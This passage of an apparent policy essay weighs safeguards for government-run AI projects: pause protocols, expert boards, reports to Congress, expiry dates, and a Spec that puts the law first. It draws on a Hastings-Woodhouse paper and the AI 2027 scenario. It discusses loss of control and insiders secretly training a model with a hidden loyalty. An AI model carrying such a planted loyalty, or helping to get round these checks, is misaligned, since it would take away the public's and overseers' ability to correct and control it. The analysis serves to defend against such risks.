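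Overseers would also have little time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Department's inspector general as a possible source of oversight. The department sends the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and must publish them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security. At Agent-4's pace, the project would make about 26 years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between reports, so a schedule that is sensible for a weapons contract would be too slow.

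Congress has the most influence before the government hands important work to the AI. A law could bar the project from putting its models in charge of weapons, police work or vote-counting systems until Congress had approved each use. This would protect the public better than a right to be told afterwards, because legislators could still refuse. Refusing would be hard during a foreign war or an arms race, however. In *AI 2027*, an arms race leads both the United States and China to build robot armies.

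### Safety features for a government project

The 2025 paper by Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more extreme arrangement, in which the US government runs a single project to build AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She announces four priorities for the project but names only three: to keep assessing how difficult alignment is, to remain able to abandon the race, and to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI exists. The paper's seven safety features are more concrete:

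- **Information escalation.** Technical teams report regularly, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. An employee who disagrees with a decision can stay anonymous while a representative argues the case.
- **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run briefly, but a longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
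- **Board oversight.** The board of technical experts needs a supermajority to approve dangerous steps, such as the first internal use of a new model.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** Separate teams check how the project manages risk and estimate how large it is.
- **A geopolitics division.** A body separate from the developers tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises, including an "internal coup".
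- **A verification project.** Researchers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- **A plan for automated research.** The project sets a hard limit on how much AI may speed up its work, so that people can keep up.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these features mainly to prevent accidents and loss of control, and treats the concentration of power as beyond the paper's scope. Some of them would still help prevent it. Her board can stop a model but, as far as possible, has no say in how the country uses AI for strategic purposes. That would make it much harder for the board to take over the country than for the committee in *AI 2027*, which controls the Spec and even decides how much help candidates get in an election.

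Her pause rule is also hard to abuse for long. Either the President or a junior employee can stop a training run, but the employee cannot start one. Longer pauses need approval because someone could use them to sabotage the project, but a brief delay does far less harm than a successful coup.

The plan for responding to an internal coup is less convincing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a group of engineers, but if the President were one of the plotters, the military would answer to someone it was supposed to stop.

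*Trump v. Slaughter* also weakens the proposed board. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that its members be appointed much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints that board's five members with Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress could copy those rules, but a board with binding powers over an AI project would exercise executive power, so the President could probably dismiss members over their votes.

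### One project or several

The best argument for a single project is that it can stop without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that such a project could apply one set of thresholds for pausing, whereas companies in a race may lower their standards to keep up with the least careful one. Inspectors would also have fewer places to guard and fewer models to study.

If a country has only one project, anyone who controls it has no domestic rival. With several, a plotter who captured one company's model would still face the others, and the government could use one developer's model to check another's for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any centralised project against coups.

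The AI Futures Project also favours having several developers in its Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an August 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say the plan aims to keep the whole process reversible. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A decade would give courts and legislatures time to notice and respond to an abuse.

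In an online discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one worry was that the United States and China could begin Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. They might, for example, abolish zero data retention, under which AI providers keep no record of what their customers ask. A member of the Plan A team agreed but said the alternatives have the same problem, and that the plan at least gives more companies advanced AI and lets the public see more of what those companies do.

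That is a reasonable defence, but the number of companies can be a misleading measure of their independence when governments control the supply of chips. Ten companies that all need the same government's permission to buy chips might be less independent of it than two companies that don't.

People who disagree about centralisation are often worried about different dangers. A single project with a reliable way to stop looks attractive if the main threat is misaligned AI, but risky if the main threat is ambitious people who might capture it. A joint committee over one developer would be safest while that developer still had strong competitors. In *AI 2027*, the President removes the competitors just before the committee becomes powerful and makes their chief executives members, so the people best placed to resist the committee join it.

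### Five safeguards compared

Two hypothetical plots show how the main safeguards differ. In the first, seven of a committee's ten members order its AI to help them rig an election. In the second, the chief executive and two engineers secretly train the next model to obey them.

| Safeguard | Seven members order the AI to rig an election | Three insiders plant a secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logs | The other three members can find the order and expose it | Little help unless the insiders used a logged model |
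| Joint approval of Spec changes | No help if the existing Spec lets a majority give the order | Makes the change a clear breach, but doesn't detect it |
| A Spec that puts the law above any officeholder | The AI refuses | The current model refuses to help if the Spec also bans secret loyalties |
| Reports to Congress | Legislators find out, possibly after the election | Legislators find out only if an auditor does |
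| An expiry date | Limits how long the seven keep their authority | The loyalty remains after the authority ends |

A Spec that puts the law first is the only one of the five that could stop the election plot even if nobody discovered it. *AI 2027* suggests testing military AIs extensively to make sure they would not help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, the AIs could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers.

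But obeying the law is not enough, because an order to make future models loyal to one person might be legal. The Spec must therefore also ban the AI from helping with unapproved changes to a future model's goals, like the ban in *AI 2027*. Someone must also decide what the law means. The President would be above the law in practice if the AI accepted any legal opinion from the President's lawyers, but if the AI relied entirely on its own reading, officials might be unable to correct a mistake. For the most serious orders, such as those to use force inside the country, the Spec could require the AI to wait for a court's approval before acting.

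Even this would not protect against the three insiders if they trained the new model without help from the old one. Finding their work in time would take an independent audit and a rule that nobody could use the new model until the audit was complete. The shared logs would then be useful evidence, particularly if the auditors could compare them with the computing power the project had used. A large training run that appeared in the electricity records but not in the logs would need an explanation.

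Reports to Congress would be more useful if they went out automatically after certain events, such as the dismissal of a member or a request to change the chain of command, because a committee planning to abuse its power could not be trusted to decide what to report. It would also help if opposition legislators received the reports at the same time as everyone else.

An expiry date is simple and does not require anyone to prove wrongdoing. Congress could create the committee for one year, after which its members would lose their authority unless both chambers voted to renew it. The members could use a powerful AI to help them argue for renewal, so the law should forbid that. It should also specify what happens to the AI if the committee expires. If control returned to the company, the chief executive would have a good reason to let the committee expire, and if it passed to the White House,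 so would the President. A safer law would shut down the most powerful models and allow weaker ones to be used only for an approved list of essential purposes until Congress chose a new arrangement.
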